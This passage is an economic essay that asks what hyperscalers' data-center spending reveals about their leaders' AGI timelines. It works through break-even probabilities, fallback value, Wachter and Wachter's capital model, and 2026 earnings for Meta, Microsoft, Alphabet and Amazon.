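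The asymmetry depends on nearly all believers choosing to build, but some might lack the money or expect better algorithms to matter more than extra hardware. If half of the believers built and only 5% of the others did, believers would be 10 times as likely as others to build and about half as likely to hold back. High spending would then be the stronger evidence. Those figures might fit a small company that borrowed heavily for a site with no other use, but not Amazon or Alphabet, which have many other ways to use capacity.

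Microsoft's retreat from planned leases in 2024 is the closest example of a company holding back on data centers. A company that expected AGI by 2028 would have had good reason to keep those sites, and even more reason to keep competitors from getting them. The retreat is therefore some evidence that Microsoft's leaders didn't expect AGI that soon, but it isn't strong evidence, because Satya Nadella's concerns about location, chip generations and dependence on OpenAI could also explain it.

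Nadella's other remarks in the interview fit that reading. He told Dwarkesh Patel that AI might be the biggest change since the Industrial Revolution, but he regarded it as a tool. He expected economic growth to come only after companies reorganized their work around it. The Industrial Revolution spread for about 70 years before growth appeared, and he thought a change that once took that long, or even 150 years, might now take 20 or 25.

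Microsoft nevertheless expects to spend about $170 billion on capex in 2026, more than Meta, whose chief executive describes superintelligence within a few years as a serious possibility. If Nadella meant what he said, a company can be one of the world's largest builders of AI data centers even though its leader expects the technology to take decades to spread.

### Reading an AGI probability from capex

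David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, took the opposite view in *AI CapEx Now Hinges on Deus ex machina* (2025), arguing that only AGI could justify the investments companies were proposing for the coming decade. He imagined a "market-implied AGI probability" that rises with total data center spending, and compared it with the probability scientists would reach from their own understanding of the technology. He argued that the two were diverging because spending was rising while prominent researchers were lengthening their timelines.

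The inference works if *F* is low and AGI is the only good outcome. Cahn considers the idea of stockpiling computing power for later use tenuous because the equipment depreciates, which is a fair point for accelerators. But spending alone can't produce a probability, because the result also depends on *S*, which Cahn doesn't estimate. If *F* is 0.2, the same purchase implies a *p* of at least 62% if *S* is 1.5, 29% if *S* is 3, and 8% if *S* is 10.

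His own observation has another explanation. If spending keeps rising while informed people become less confident of early AGI, perhaps much of the spending never depended on early AGI. A company can build because customers are waiting, and a researcher's revised forecast for 2027 need not affect that decision.

Cahn writes that Microsoft and Amazon increasingly seem to be trying to get people to adopt existing AI, whereas only AGI can explain the strategy of Meta, Oracle and CoreWeave. But total spending doesn't follow this division. Amazon and Microsoft plan about $390 billion of capex in 2026, compared with about $205 billion for Meta and Oracle. Unlike the others, Oracle and CoreWeave borrow heavily and have few uses of their own for accelerators, so they have a low *F*. Even in their case, the lender or landlord may be relying on a customer's belief in AGI without sharing it.

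Events since then have also weakened the claim that AGI is the only possible justification. The slowdown in model progress that Cahn described didn't last. Zuckerberg told analysts in July 2026 that the market for coding agents had grown very quickly within a year, and rents for older chips also rose. Capacity ordered in 2025 has so far had a better fallback than Cahn expected. But his argument gets stronger as companies build more, because *F* falls with each additional gigawatt.

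### Fear of falling behind

Executives often explain the spending by the danger of building too little. Part of that danger depends on AGI, because a company without enough capacity when superintelligence arrived would miss the payoff, which *S* already covers. But a company can also lose customers next year to a rival with a better assistant, whether or not AGI ever arrives.

Let *L* be the loss to its existing business that a company prevents with each dollar it invests, regardless of AGI. The break-even probability becomes

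*p*\* = (1 − *F* − *L*) / (*S* − *F*)

With *S* at 3 and *F* at 0.6, *p*\* is 17% if the spending protects no existing business. It falls to 8% if each dollar spent protects 20 cents of existing business, and to zero if it protects 40 cents. An outsider who leaves out *L* would infer that the company believes in AGI when it was only protecting its revenue.

In July 2024, Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told analysts that the risk of underinvesting was "dramatically greater" than the risk of overinvesting, NBC DFW reported. He also argued that any surplus would be widely useful within Alphabet and would last a long time, making the fallback argument more than a year before Zuckerberg set it out in detail. That same week, Zuckerberg said on a podcast that companies might find in hindsight that they had overspent by some billions of dollars, but he considered being left behind the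 worse mistake.

By September 2025, the amount Zuckerberg was willing to risk misspending had grown to "a couple hundred billion dollars". Fortune (2025) reports that he called this outcome very unfortunate but saw more risk in building too slowly if superintelligence became possible. Meta had recently committed at least $600 billion through 2028 to data centers and its other operations in the United States. If he meant that Meta might lose a third of that sum, *F* for the whole programme would be about 0.67 and, with *S* at 3, *p*\* would be about 14%. The remark was offhand, but it suggests that he could have justified the plan to himself without thinking early superintelligence likely.

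Other executives have pointed to customers instead. According to IEEE ComSoc's *AI infrastructure spending boom*, Microsoft's Amy Hood said the company had been short of capacity for many quarters, and Amazon's Andy Jassy said AWS earned money from each new batch of capacity immediately. Fortune (2026) reported that in February 2026 Pichai defended Alphabet's plan by citing growing demand at Google Cloud. These reasons require no view about AGI. They also don't show that *F* is above 1, because a machine can earn money from its first day and still never earn back its price.

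An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) argues that Pichai reacted to OpenAI's chatbot out of fear and joined an arms race that damages Alphabet's own business, since AI summaries in search results lead people to stop clicking on links. If this is right, *L* is smaller than Pichai thinks and could be negative. But what a company's spending reveals depends on its leaders' beliefs, even mistaken ones. On this account, Pichai was responding to OpenAI's next product and to investors, and his views on AGI hardly mattered.

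If data centers served only to defend a company's existing business against rivals, they would have to protect a great deal of profit to justify their cost. Dubach, in *AI Capex Arms Race*, calculates that $175 billion of capex at Alphabet would add $35 billion of depreciation a year over five years, before a 10% cost of capital. With the cost of capital, the first-year total is about $52 billion. If the data centers earned nothing else, Alphabet's CEO, Sundar Pichai, would have to fear losing about that much profit in a year. Fear of rivals could more plausibly justify the remaining cost if other uses paid back most of it.

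Rivalry also makes total spending a poor way to count how many companies believe AGI is close. If one company builds because its leaders are convinced, competitors that don't share the belief may build too, to avoid losing customers or engineers. An outsider who sees five companies spending heavily might infer that all five are convinced when only one is. It could even be that none are, if each company overestimates how convinced the others are.

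The argument about underinvesting also sets no limit on spending. Zuckerberg was using it when Meta spent $39 billion in 2024, and was still using it as the company planned for a year in which it would spend about $140 billion. Because the argument fits both amounts, an outsider can't tell from it how much of the increase came from a change in his beliefs.

### Whether Meta acted on its fallback

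Meta was about to raise its spending sharply at the time of its October 2025 call, and the fallback uses made that sound less risky. Zuckerberg described them in his prepared remarks and went into more detail when an analyst asked how the spending would affect earnings and cash flow. If he was trying to reassure investors, he failed, because the shares plunged on fears that the investments wouldn't pay off, according to Bloomberg's *Meta’s 2026 Plan to Spend Even More on AI Shakes Investors* (2025).

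Meta's actions over the following year are better evidence than its statements to investors. The next table compares the steps Zuckerberg described with what the company later did.

| What Zuckerberg described in October 2025 | What Meta had done by October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Use extra capacity to improve ads and recommendations | Ran larger models in both, and reported gains |
| Offer an API service to outsiders | Opened a paid API in July 2026 |
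| Sell computing power to outsiders | Explored a cloud business and held early talks, but announced no lease |
| Slow new construction if it overbuilt | Did the opposite: quarterly capex rose from $19.4 billion to $34.9 billion |

Meta took enough of these steps to show that it was serious about the fallback. Its willingness to slow down is still untested, because it hasn't had a surplus. It went to considerable lengths to keep building. Its debt rose from $28.8 billion in September 2025 to $83.7 billion in June 2026, although its cash and securities also roughly doubled, to $90.3 billion. In October 2026, Gerut reports, Meta said it would move investment from its virtual reality business to AI and create a new class of stock to help pay for the effort.

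Zuckerberg controls a majority of Meta's votes, so he can keep spending after a fall in the share price that might stop another chief executive. Meta's spending therefore reflects one person's judgment more directly than Microsoft's or Amazon's does. This helps outsiders infer his beliefs from the spending, but it also makes Meta a poor guide to what the rest of the industry believes.

Meta's reluctance to sell its computing power may reveal more than its decision to build. If outsiders offered a rent that would return $1.20 for each dollar Meta had spent, and Meta turned it down, Meta would show that it expected at least that much from using the machines itself. With *S* at 3 and an internal fallback of 0.6, this would require a *p* of at least 25%, compared with 17% for the decision to build.

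But the internal fallback may well be higher than 0.6. Zuckerberg expects to earn more from selling intelligence than from renting out machines, and on the same July 2026 call he predicted that within about five years billions of people would have a personal agent working for them around the clock. He could keep the chips for that product without expecting AGI. He also hasn't disclosed how large a premium outsiders offered, so nobody can calculate the real threshold.

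### Physical choices that would reveal more

The design of a data center can be better evidence than its cost. A design choice is evidence about timeline beliefs if it lowers *F* and a company that expected AGI to come late would have chosen differently. Many of the features that make AI sites look like bets on AGI do lower *F*, but a company that expected AGI to come late would have chosen them too.

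Remote sites have fewer fallback uses, but a company with long timelines might build there too, because land and electricity are cheaper and easier to obtain. The location would be stronger evidence about the company's timelines if it had passed over a site near its users that was equally affordable and quick to build on.

A hall that could only train models would be stronger evidence of its owner's beliefs, since the owner couldn't sell its capacity for other work if the next model disappointed. Few such halls seem to exist, and even Fairwater's GPUs can also be used to serve users' requests. Purchases of specialized chips may be a better sign. If Google bought far more of its 8t training chips than its inference chips, that would reveal more than spending the same money on Nvidia GPUs, which work well for both training and inference.

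The clearest example under construction is probably networking that only training jobs need. Microsoft is connecting its Atlanta buildings with a very fast network and linking them to its Wisconsin sites so that one training job can run across both regions. Answering a customer's chatbot question doesn't require two regions at once. Microsoft's Scott Guthrie told Patel that the Atlanta building would provide about ten times the computing power used to train GPT-5, and Nadella said the campus was built essentially for training jobs.

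Patel asked whether this was a big bet that future models would need two whole regions to train. Nadella replied that Microsoft would use the sites for other AI work too. The network is also only about a tenth of a site's cost. If it were worthless for fallback uses, *F* might fall from 0.8 to 0.7, which would raise *p*\* only from 9% to 13%. And a company might want a much larger model simply because it would sell better than the current one.

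Companies have often spent money, or given up sales, to keep *F* high. Microsoft, for example, has avoided building everything for one generation of chips, and it rents from neoclouds and even from Oracle to cover shortfalls. These choices suggest Microsoft's leaders weren't sure what they would need, though someone who expected AGI soon could be just as unsure which chips it would run on.

Meta is also keeping its plans flexible. In October 2025, Li said the company was preparing sites in stages and forming partnerships that gave it "option value" for future needs. In July 2026, Meta announced a venture with the investment firm BlackRock to develop a one-gigawatt data center in El Paso, Texas. When outside investors share the cost, Meta has less of its own money at risk, so its decision to build reveals less about its leaders' beliefs.

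Meta's plan for 2028, to build the sites first and decide on servers later, requires the least belief in early AGI. Two idle years would cost about 42 cents per dollar if the data centers were full of servers, but only about 10 cents if Meta had waited to buy them. Suppose early AGI would bring a net gain of $2 in both cases, because the servers could arrive in time. Then *p*\* is about 17% for the filled data centers and 5% for the empty ones.

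Leaders who were sure AGI would arrive by 2028 would have less reason to wait, although even they might delay ordering chips to get a newer generation.

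## Whether the spending has outgrown its fallback uses

A company with spare accelerators puts them first where they earn most. Fallback value, *F*, therefore falls as capacity grows, and the last dollar spent can earn very little even if the average return across the fleet is decent. This is the best argument for reading the spending as evidence of belief in AGI. Existing businesses could perhaps absorb the $226 billion that the five hyperscalers spent in 2024, but the last dollar of a $755 billion year may pay off only if there is a very large AI boom.

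The October 2026 results support part of this argument. Fitzgerald (2026) calculates in *Follow the CAPEX* that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta had $62 billion of free cash flow over the previous twelve months, down from $209 billion a year earlier. Alphabet has committed to $924 billion of future purchases. Some of the older businesses that might use surplus capacity are growing slowly. Chittum (2026) reports in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* that Google Search grew by 12% in the third quarter, down from 17% in the second, and that Amazon's advertising also grew by 12%, less than analysts expected.

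Low free cash flow alone is weak evidence that a company expects AGI, since any fast-growing business that buys equipment before its customers pay will run short of cash. It is harder to determine how much the equipment has to earn and whether anything less than AGI could earn it.

### How large a boom the spending needs

Wachter and Wachter estimate the size of the AI boom that would justify the investment. They divide the economy into an AI sector and everything else. Each sector's output depends on its productivity, *z*, and its capital, *K*, meaning its equipment and buildings:

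output = *z*^(2/3) × *K*^(1/3)

Capital has diminishing returns, so doubling it without a rise in productivity increases output by only 26%. Productivity in the AI sector usually stays the same but occasionally jumps. Companies know how likely a jump is, but not when one will happen.

Companies add capital until the last dollar earns only its user cost. Wachter and Wachter assume AI capital loses 25% of its value a year and investors require a 15% return, so the last dollar must earn 40 cents a year. When productivity jumps, every dollar of capital earns more, and companies build until diminishing returns bring the last dollar back to 40 cents. This happens when capital has grown by the same multiple as productivity.

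The growth of the capital stock therefore gives the size of the jump. Wachter and Wachter assume that the $155 billion the five companies spent in 2022 was just enough to replace what wore out. At 25% a year, that implies a stock of $620 billion. They put spending from 2024 to 2027 at $2,452 billion, including their own estimate of $1,090 billion for 2027. If *J* is the multiple by which productivity jumped,

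2,452 = 620 × [0.25 + (*J* − 1) + 3 × 0.25 × *J*]

The terms in brackets cover a year of replacing the old stock, the expansion to the new one, and three years of replacing the larger stock. Solving the equation gives a *J* of about 2.7 and a new stock of about $1.67 trillion.

The same model shows how badly the last dollar would do if productivity had not jumped at all. In the next table, *F* is the last dollar's yearly earnings divided by the 40 cents it needs, assuming it keeps earning at that rate.

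| Capital stock, $ billions | Last dollar earns per year, without a jump | *F* of the last dollar |
|---|---|---|
| 620 | 40 cents | 1.00 |
| 930 | 31 cents | 0.76 |
| 1,240 | 25 cents | 0.63 |
| 1,670 | 21 cents | 0.52 |

At $1,670 billion, the last dollar would earn less in a year than the 25 cents of value it loses, so its owner would lose money even if investors required no return. If early AGI returned $3 per dollar, that last dollar would break even if the probability of early AGI were about 19%, while the first added dollar would break even at a probability close to zero.

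But these figures are based on AI being no more useful than it was in 2022, which is much too pessimistic for a fallback. Wachter and Wachter treat the 2.7-fold jump as having already happened, and use it to explain all of the spending through 2027. They then consider a 50% chance of another jump of the same size in each of 2029 and 2030.

| Scenario | Further jumps | Probability | Addition to GDP by 2030 | AI sector's share of output | Yearly AI investment afterwards, $ billions |
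|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 5% | 8% | 441 |
| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 20% | 19% | 1,186 |
| Singularity | 2 | 25% | 58% | 39% | 3,192 |

The moderate scenario matters most for timelines because the spending through 2027 still pays off without a further breakthrough. Wachter and Wachter contrast its extra 5% of GDP with the economist Daron Acemoglu's much smaller estimate that AI will raise productivity across the economy by about 0.7 percentage points in ten years. But 5% is still far less than most people would expect from machines that could do nearly all human work. A company that believes in the moderate scenario could therefore build everything it has planned and still not expect AGI until 2045.

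Investment would still fall by more than half after 2027 in that scenario, because the companies would have the capacity they wanted and would only need to replace it. Chip suppliers would suffer, and outsiders might conclude that the hyperscalers had lost faith in AGI, even though their beliefs hadn't changed.

### How firm the 2.7 is

Some of the $155 billion that the companies spent in 2022 was not for AI. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that this makes the starting stock of AI capital too large and the jump too small. They refer to Appendix A.4 for the effect, but that appendix covers only depreciation rates and the starting stocks, and doesn't include a test of this effect. Under their formula, if a quarter of the 2022 spending was not for AI, and that part stayed constant in later years, the jump rises to about 3.2. If half was not for AI, it rises to 4.4.

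Slower depreciation instead lowers the jump. About a third of the money goes into sites that last for decades, so Wachter and Wachter also try average depreciation of 15% a year, which gives a jump of 2.2. The increases in the companies' plans since June hardly change the result. With $795 billion for 2026 and $1.1 trillion for 2027, the jump is still about 2.7.

Wachter and Wachter's model doesn't let AI capital move to the rest of the economy if the boom disappoints. This omission matters less for fungibility than it may seem, because the model's AI sector is whatever the five companies spend capex on, which already includes ad ranking, storage and databases. Part of the 2.7-fold jump could reflect better advertising and heavier use of ordinary servers.

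They leave out the possibility that these businesses would have needed more capacity anyway as they gained customers. If half of the $1.05 trillion of added capital could earn its user cost that way, the rest would need a jump of only about 1.8. Nobody has a good estimate of the true share. Conventional cloud computing and ranking could fill some of the new capacity, but probably not half.

A bigger difficulty is that companies can invest too much for reasons unrelated to how productive AI is. Wachter and Wachter cite work by Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980) on research races in which the winner takes nearly everything. Each company invests as if it might win, and together they spend more than is best for the group. Wachter and Wachter allow for this by repeating the calculation for each company as if it expected to be the only survivor. The resulting jumps are 2.0 for Amazon, 2.5 for Meta, 3.1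 for Alphabet, 3.6 for Microsoft and 6.1 for Oracle.

That ranking doesn't match what the companies' leaders say about AGI. Microsoft's figure is well above Meta's, although Satya Nadella describes AI as a tool that will take decades to spread and Mark Zuckerberg is preparing for superintelligence. The figures mostly reflect each company's starting point. Amazon's 2022 spending included a huge delivery network, while Oracle spent only $5 billion that year and later won OpenAI's order.

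### A bill of $667 billion a year

Some people who think the hyperscalers expect AGI soon have used Wachter and Wachter's figures to calculate how much the spending must earn each year. By the end of 2027, about $800 billion of the $2.45 trillion of purchases will have worn out, leaving equipment and buildings worth $1.67 trillion. To cover a 25% annual loss of value and a 15% annual return, these assets have to earn about $667 billion a year in gross profit (revenue minus running costs, before depreciation).

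They then ask who could pay it. American software engineers cost their employers about $450 billion a year. If AI replaced all of them and the hyperscalers kept a third of the savings, they would receive only $150 billion. Tasks that AI could help with account for about $8.5 trillion of American wages, 59% of the total. To collect $667 billion at the same one-third share, the hyperscalers would need AI to save employers about 24% of those wages. They conclude that the hyperscalers must expect AGI soon, since their finance departments can do this arithmetic.

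The $667 billion is the break-even condition from Wachter and Wachter's model in another form, 40 cents per dollar on $1.67 trillion, so it depends on the same assumptions and isn't independent evidence. The other rows of the table show the surviving stock recalculated with each year's purchases starting to lose value mid-year.

| Assumptions | Surviving stock, $ trillions | Needed per year, $ billions |
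|---|---|---|
| Original: 25% loss of value, 15% return | 1.67 | 667 |
| Leaving out $155 billion a year, the 2022 level of spending | 1.34 | 534 |
| 15% loss of value, 15% return | 1.98 | 593 |
| 15% loss of value, 10% return | 1.98 | 495 |
| 15% and 10%, also leaving out the 2022 level | 1.52 | 381 |

Even the lowest figure is a great deal of money, so the argument still supports the claim that the companies expect AI to be very valuable. But it also counts equipment they haven't bought yet. The equipment they will have bought between 2024 and the end of 2026 is worth about $1.05 trillion at the original rates and needs to earn about $420 billion a year. The rest depends on purchases in 2027, which they can still cut.

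The inference from $667 billion to AGI is much weaker. If AI saved employers a quarter of the cost of the tasks it could help with, it would be extremely useful, but people would still be doing the other three quarters. A coding assistant that lets four programmers do the work of five saves 20%. The calculation also counts only American wages, although the hyperscalers sell worldwide and earn money from advertising and consumer subscriptions.

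Much depends on how large a share of the savings the hyperscalers keep. If they kept a tenth instead of a third, AI would have to save 79% of those wages, which would be hard without something close to AGI. People who expect a low share often cite Nordhaus (2004). *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* estimates that innovators kept only about 2.2% of the value their innovations created, but it counts only profits above the normal return on investment. Most of the $667 billion is the ordinary cost of owning equipment, which customers have to cover if the supplier is to keep replacing it.

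Another part of the argument is that no middle outcome is profitable. Either AGI arrives and the leading laboratories stay ahead, or governments ban open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run), or those models catch up and competition removes the profits. The last possibility is a real threat to OpenAI and Anthropic, but less of one to a company that owns data centers, because open-weight models also need computers. Zuckerberg told analysts on Meta's July 2026 call that "someone still needs to run the models", and that the capacity to do so would remain an advantage.

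There is a middle outcome in which AI models become cheap, people use them heavily, and the owners of the data centers earn a normal return. Those owners would do badly if they had built more capacity than even heavy use required, as happened to the owners of optical fiber after 2000. AGI is only one of several ways to avoid that oversupply.

### The plans that might really need AGI

David Cahn's claim that nothing short of AGI would justify the investment makes more sense at the scale he was discussing. He was responding to talk of building 100 GW, or even 250 GW, of AI data centers over the coming decade. At Epoch AI's estimate of $44 billion per GW, 100 GW would cost $4.4 trillion and 250 GW $11 trillion.

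Wachter and Wachter calculate how much AI capital companies would want after 2030 in each of their scenarios: $1.8 trillion in the moderate one, $4.7 trillion in the transformative one and $12.8 trillion in the singularity. By that measure, 100 GW would require almost one more jump in productivity, and 250 GW nearly two. Two more jumps within a couple of years would be hard to explain without something like AGI. However, Wachter and Wachter assume a cost of only $12.5 billion per GW, at which 100 GW would fit within the moderate scenario. An outsider inferring the probability of AGI from a construction plan therefore needs to estimate the cost per GW as well as the payoff from AGI.

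Cahn also wrote when the AI market was far smaller. ChatGPT was then earning a little over $12 billion a year and Anthropic a little over $5 billion. By the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI's revenue was approaching an annual rate of $50 billion and Anthropic's was $68 billion. Their combined revenue had grown about sevenfold in roughly a year. Customers were paying for models that fell short of AGI, so ordinary demand can now explain much more of the spending than Cahn had reason to expect.

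### What Meta's 2026 spending has to earn

Meta is a good test of the argument about the last dollar because its fallback depends so heavily on one business. In July 2026 it planned to spend $130 billion to $145 billion that year. At 40 cents per dollar, those purchases must earn $52 billion to $58 billion in their first full year, or 21% to 24% of Meta's annualized second-quarter revenue of $243 billion. With October's narrower spending range and higher revenue, the share is 21% to 22%. Including what is left of the 2024 and 2025 equipment raises the amount needed to about $75 billion, or 29% of revenue.

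Meta's quarterly ad revenue grew by $13 billion in the year to September 2026, or $52 billion at an annual rate. That seems enough to cover the cost of the 2026 purchases, but advertising would have grown somewhat without better AI. If Meta's ads had grown by 12%, as Google Search and Amazon's ads did, the increase would have been $6 billion a quarter. Meta's actual increase was $7 billion a quarter more than that, or $28 billion a year.

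The $28 billion gain is close to what Meta's 2025 capex of $72 billion had to earn at the same rates. Some of the gain came from better design and some went on running costs, so this comparison overstates the return on the capex. Still, ads alone could plausibly have justified most of what Meta bought in 2025. But Meta is spending nearly twice as much in 2026, and the returns from larger ranking models diminish steeply. Meta reported a 15.7% rise in conversions on Facebook in the second quarter. Even if that rise had applied to all of Meta's ads and become revenue in full, it would be worth less than $40 billion a year, well short of what the 2026 purchases need to earn.

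Outside offers don't fill the gap either, at least at the scale journalists have reported. The lease Meta discussed with Anthropic would bring in about $5 billion a year, so Meta would need about eleven leases that size to close the gap. The premium Zuckerberg says outsiders have offered would cover the whole bill only if it applied to all of Meta's capacity and lasted for several years.

Meta (2026) reported operating income of $13.0 billion for the third quarter, down 37% from a year earlier. Gerut puts the figure at $22.9 billion without a large legal settlement, which would be a rise of about 12%. So the business was still covering the depreciation on its new equipment, although those costs did not yet include much of what Meta bought in 2026.

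Meta therefore probably needs a new product as well as better ads to justify its 2026 spending, but that product doesn't have to be superintelligence. Fitzgerald quotes the company as saying that Muse, its new AI service, takes a lot of computing power to run, but should become more than ten times as efficient within a year and profitable once its revenue has grown. An assistant that a billion people used and a fraction paid for could earn tens of billions of dollars a year. Zuckerberg could be wrong about that market, but he is betting on a consumer product, as Meta has done before.

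### What the cloud companies' spending has to earn

The same calculation is rougher for the cloud companies, because their capex also pays for warehouses, search and their own AI research. The table applies the 40-cent rate to each company's 2026 plan. The revenue figures come from *AWS Vs. Microsoft Azure Vs. Google Cloud Q3 Earnings Face-Off* (Haranas, 2026) and Meta's results.

| Company | 2026 capex, $ billions | Needed per year, $ billions | Share of the company's annualized revenue | Cloud revenue added in a year, annual rate, $ billions |
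|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 220 | 88 | 11% | 52 |
| Alphabet | 200 | 80 | 16% | 62 |
| Microsoft | 170 | 68 | 18% | 43 |
| Meta | 140 | 56 | 22% | None |

The three cloud businesses added $157 billion of annual revenue, two thirds of the $236 billion that their parent companies' 2026 purchases need. Revenue has to cover electricity, staff and software before it can pay for equipment, so the real gap is wider. But much of the equipment bought in 2026 wasn't yet working in September, and the companies say they can sell more capacity as soon as they install it.

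Operating income gives a more encouraging comparison because it already deducts running costs and depreciation, leaving only the 15% return to cover. AWS's quarterly operating income rose from $11.4 billion to $17.8 billion in a year, an increase of about $26 billion at an annual rate. If AWS receives 65% of Amazon's capex, as Fitzgerald's third-quarter figures imply, a 15% return on its share of the 2026 plan would be about $21 billion. Google Cloud's operating income rose by $30 billion at an annual rate, which equals a 15% return on all of Alphabet's 2026 capex.

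These profits somewhat overstate the return on the investment. Six-year depreciation schedules can understate how much value servers lose early on, and depreciation will rise when the latest equipment starts running. But the results are not what an outsider would expect if the fallback uses were already full, because the last machines added would then be earning little and profits would be falling behind the spending.

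Amazon's forecast does not depend on AGI arriving by a particular date. Andy Jassy told analysts in October that AWS could reach a trillion dollars in annual revenue within five to ten years. From its current $184 billion, AWS would have to grow by about 40% a year to get there in five years, or 18% a year to get there in ten. Fitzgerald found that neither Amazon nor Alphabet mentioned superintelligence when presenting their results. That is weak evidence, since executives choose their words for investors, but it is consistent with a company selling computing to customers who want it now.

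### A large AI market or early AGI

The calculations so far suggest that conventional cloud computing and better ads probably could not pay for everything the hyperscalers are building. To build on this scale, their leaders must either expect AI to earn hundreds of billions of dollars a year or see a real chance of something worth even more. But large profits from useful AI would justify the spending whether AGI arrived in 2028 or 2048.

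An outsider should therefore consider three beliefs that a company's leaders might hold: that AI will disappoint, that it will be very valuable but AGI will come late, or that AGI will come early. Suppose the outsider starts with the probabilities in the table and thinks that 10% of leaders with the first belief would spend this much, compared with 80% of those with the second and 90% of those with the third.

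| What the leaders believe | Before seeing the spending | Chance they would spend this much | After seeing the spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will disappoint | 30% | 10% | 5% |
| AI will be very valuable, but AGI will come late | 50% | 80% | 66% |
| AGI will come early | 20% | 90% | 30% |

The spending nearly rules out that the leaders expect AI to disappoint. It also raises the probability that they expect early AGI from 20% to 30%, but almost entirely because it makes that pessimistic belief so unlikely. The odds that they expect early rather than late AGI rise only from 0.40 to 0.45. An outsider who had already ruled out the pessimistic belief, perhaps after looking at cloud revenue, would therefore learn almost nothing more about the leaders' timelines from the spending.

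Someone who thinks AGI is the only way to earn $667 billion would give the middle belief a much lower chance of leading to this much spending. If that chance were 20% instead of 80%, the probability of early AGI would rise to 58%. So the disagreement is about how much AI could earn without AGI, and the best evidence for that is revenue.

By October 2026, revenue was fairly good evidence of a large market. Companies worldwide spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter, up 55% from a year earlier, according to Synergy Research Group figures that Haranas reports. The increase, about $240 billion at an annual rate, came from customers using the models available at the time. Thomas Kurian, who runs Google Cloud, attributed its growth to both AI and its ordinary services.

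The revenue from AI alone is harder to find. Wachter and Wachter report that Microsoft's AI business had reached an annual rate of $37 billion by March 2026, up 123% in a year, but none of the three large cloud companies gave a comparable figure in October. OpenAI and Anthropic were together earning almost $120 billion a year. Adding that to cloud revenue would count some money twice, because the laboratories pay much of it to the cloud companies as rent. Part of that rent also comes from investors betting on AGI, so cloud revenue can partly depend on the same belief that an outsider is trying to separate from it.

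Revenue also has to keep growing. At the original rates, the amount the five companies' equipment must earn rises by almost $250 billion, from about $420 billion a year at the end of 2026 to $667 billion a year at the end of 2027. In the year to September 2026, the three cloud businesses and Meta's advertising together added about $210 billion of annual revenue, before running costs. They will have to add considerably more in 2027 to keep up.

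Fitzgerald expects Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta to spend about a trillion dollars in 2027. If cloud revenue also accelerates, customer demand will explain most of that increase. If cloud growth slows sharply and the companies still keep orders they could cancel, belief in early AGI will become a much more likely explanation, although fear of rivals could produce the same behavior for a while.
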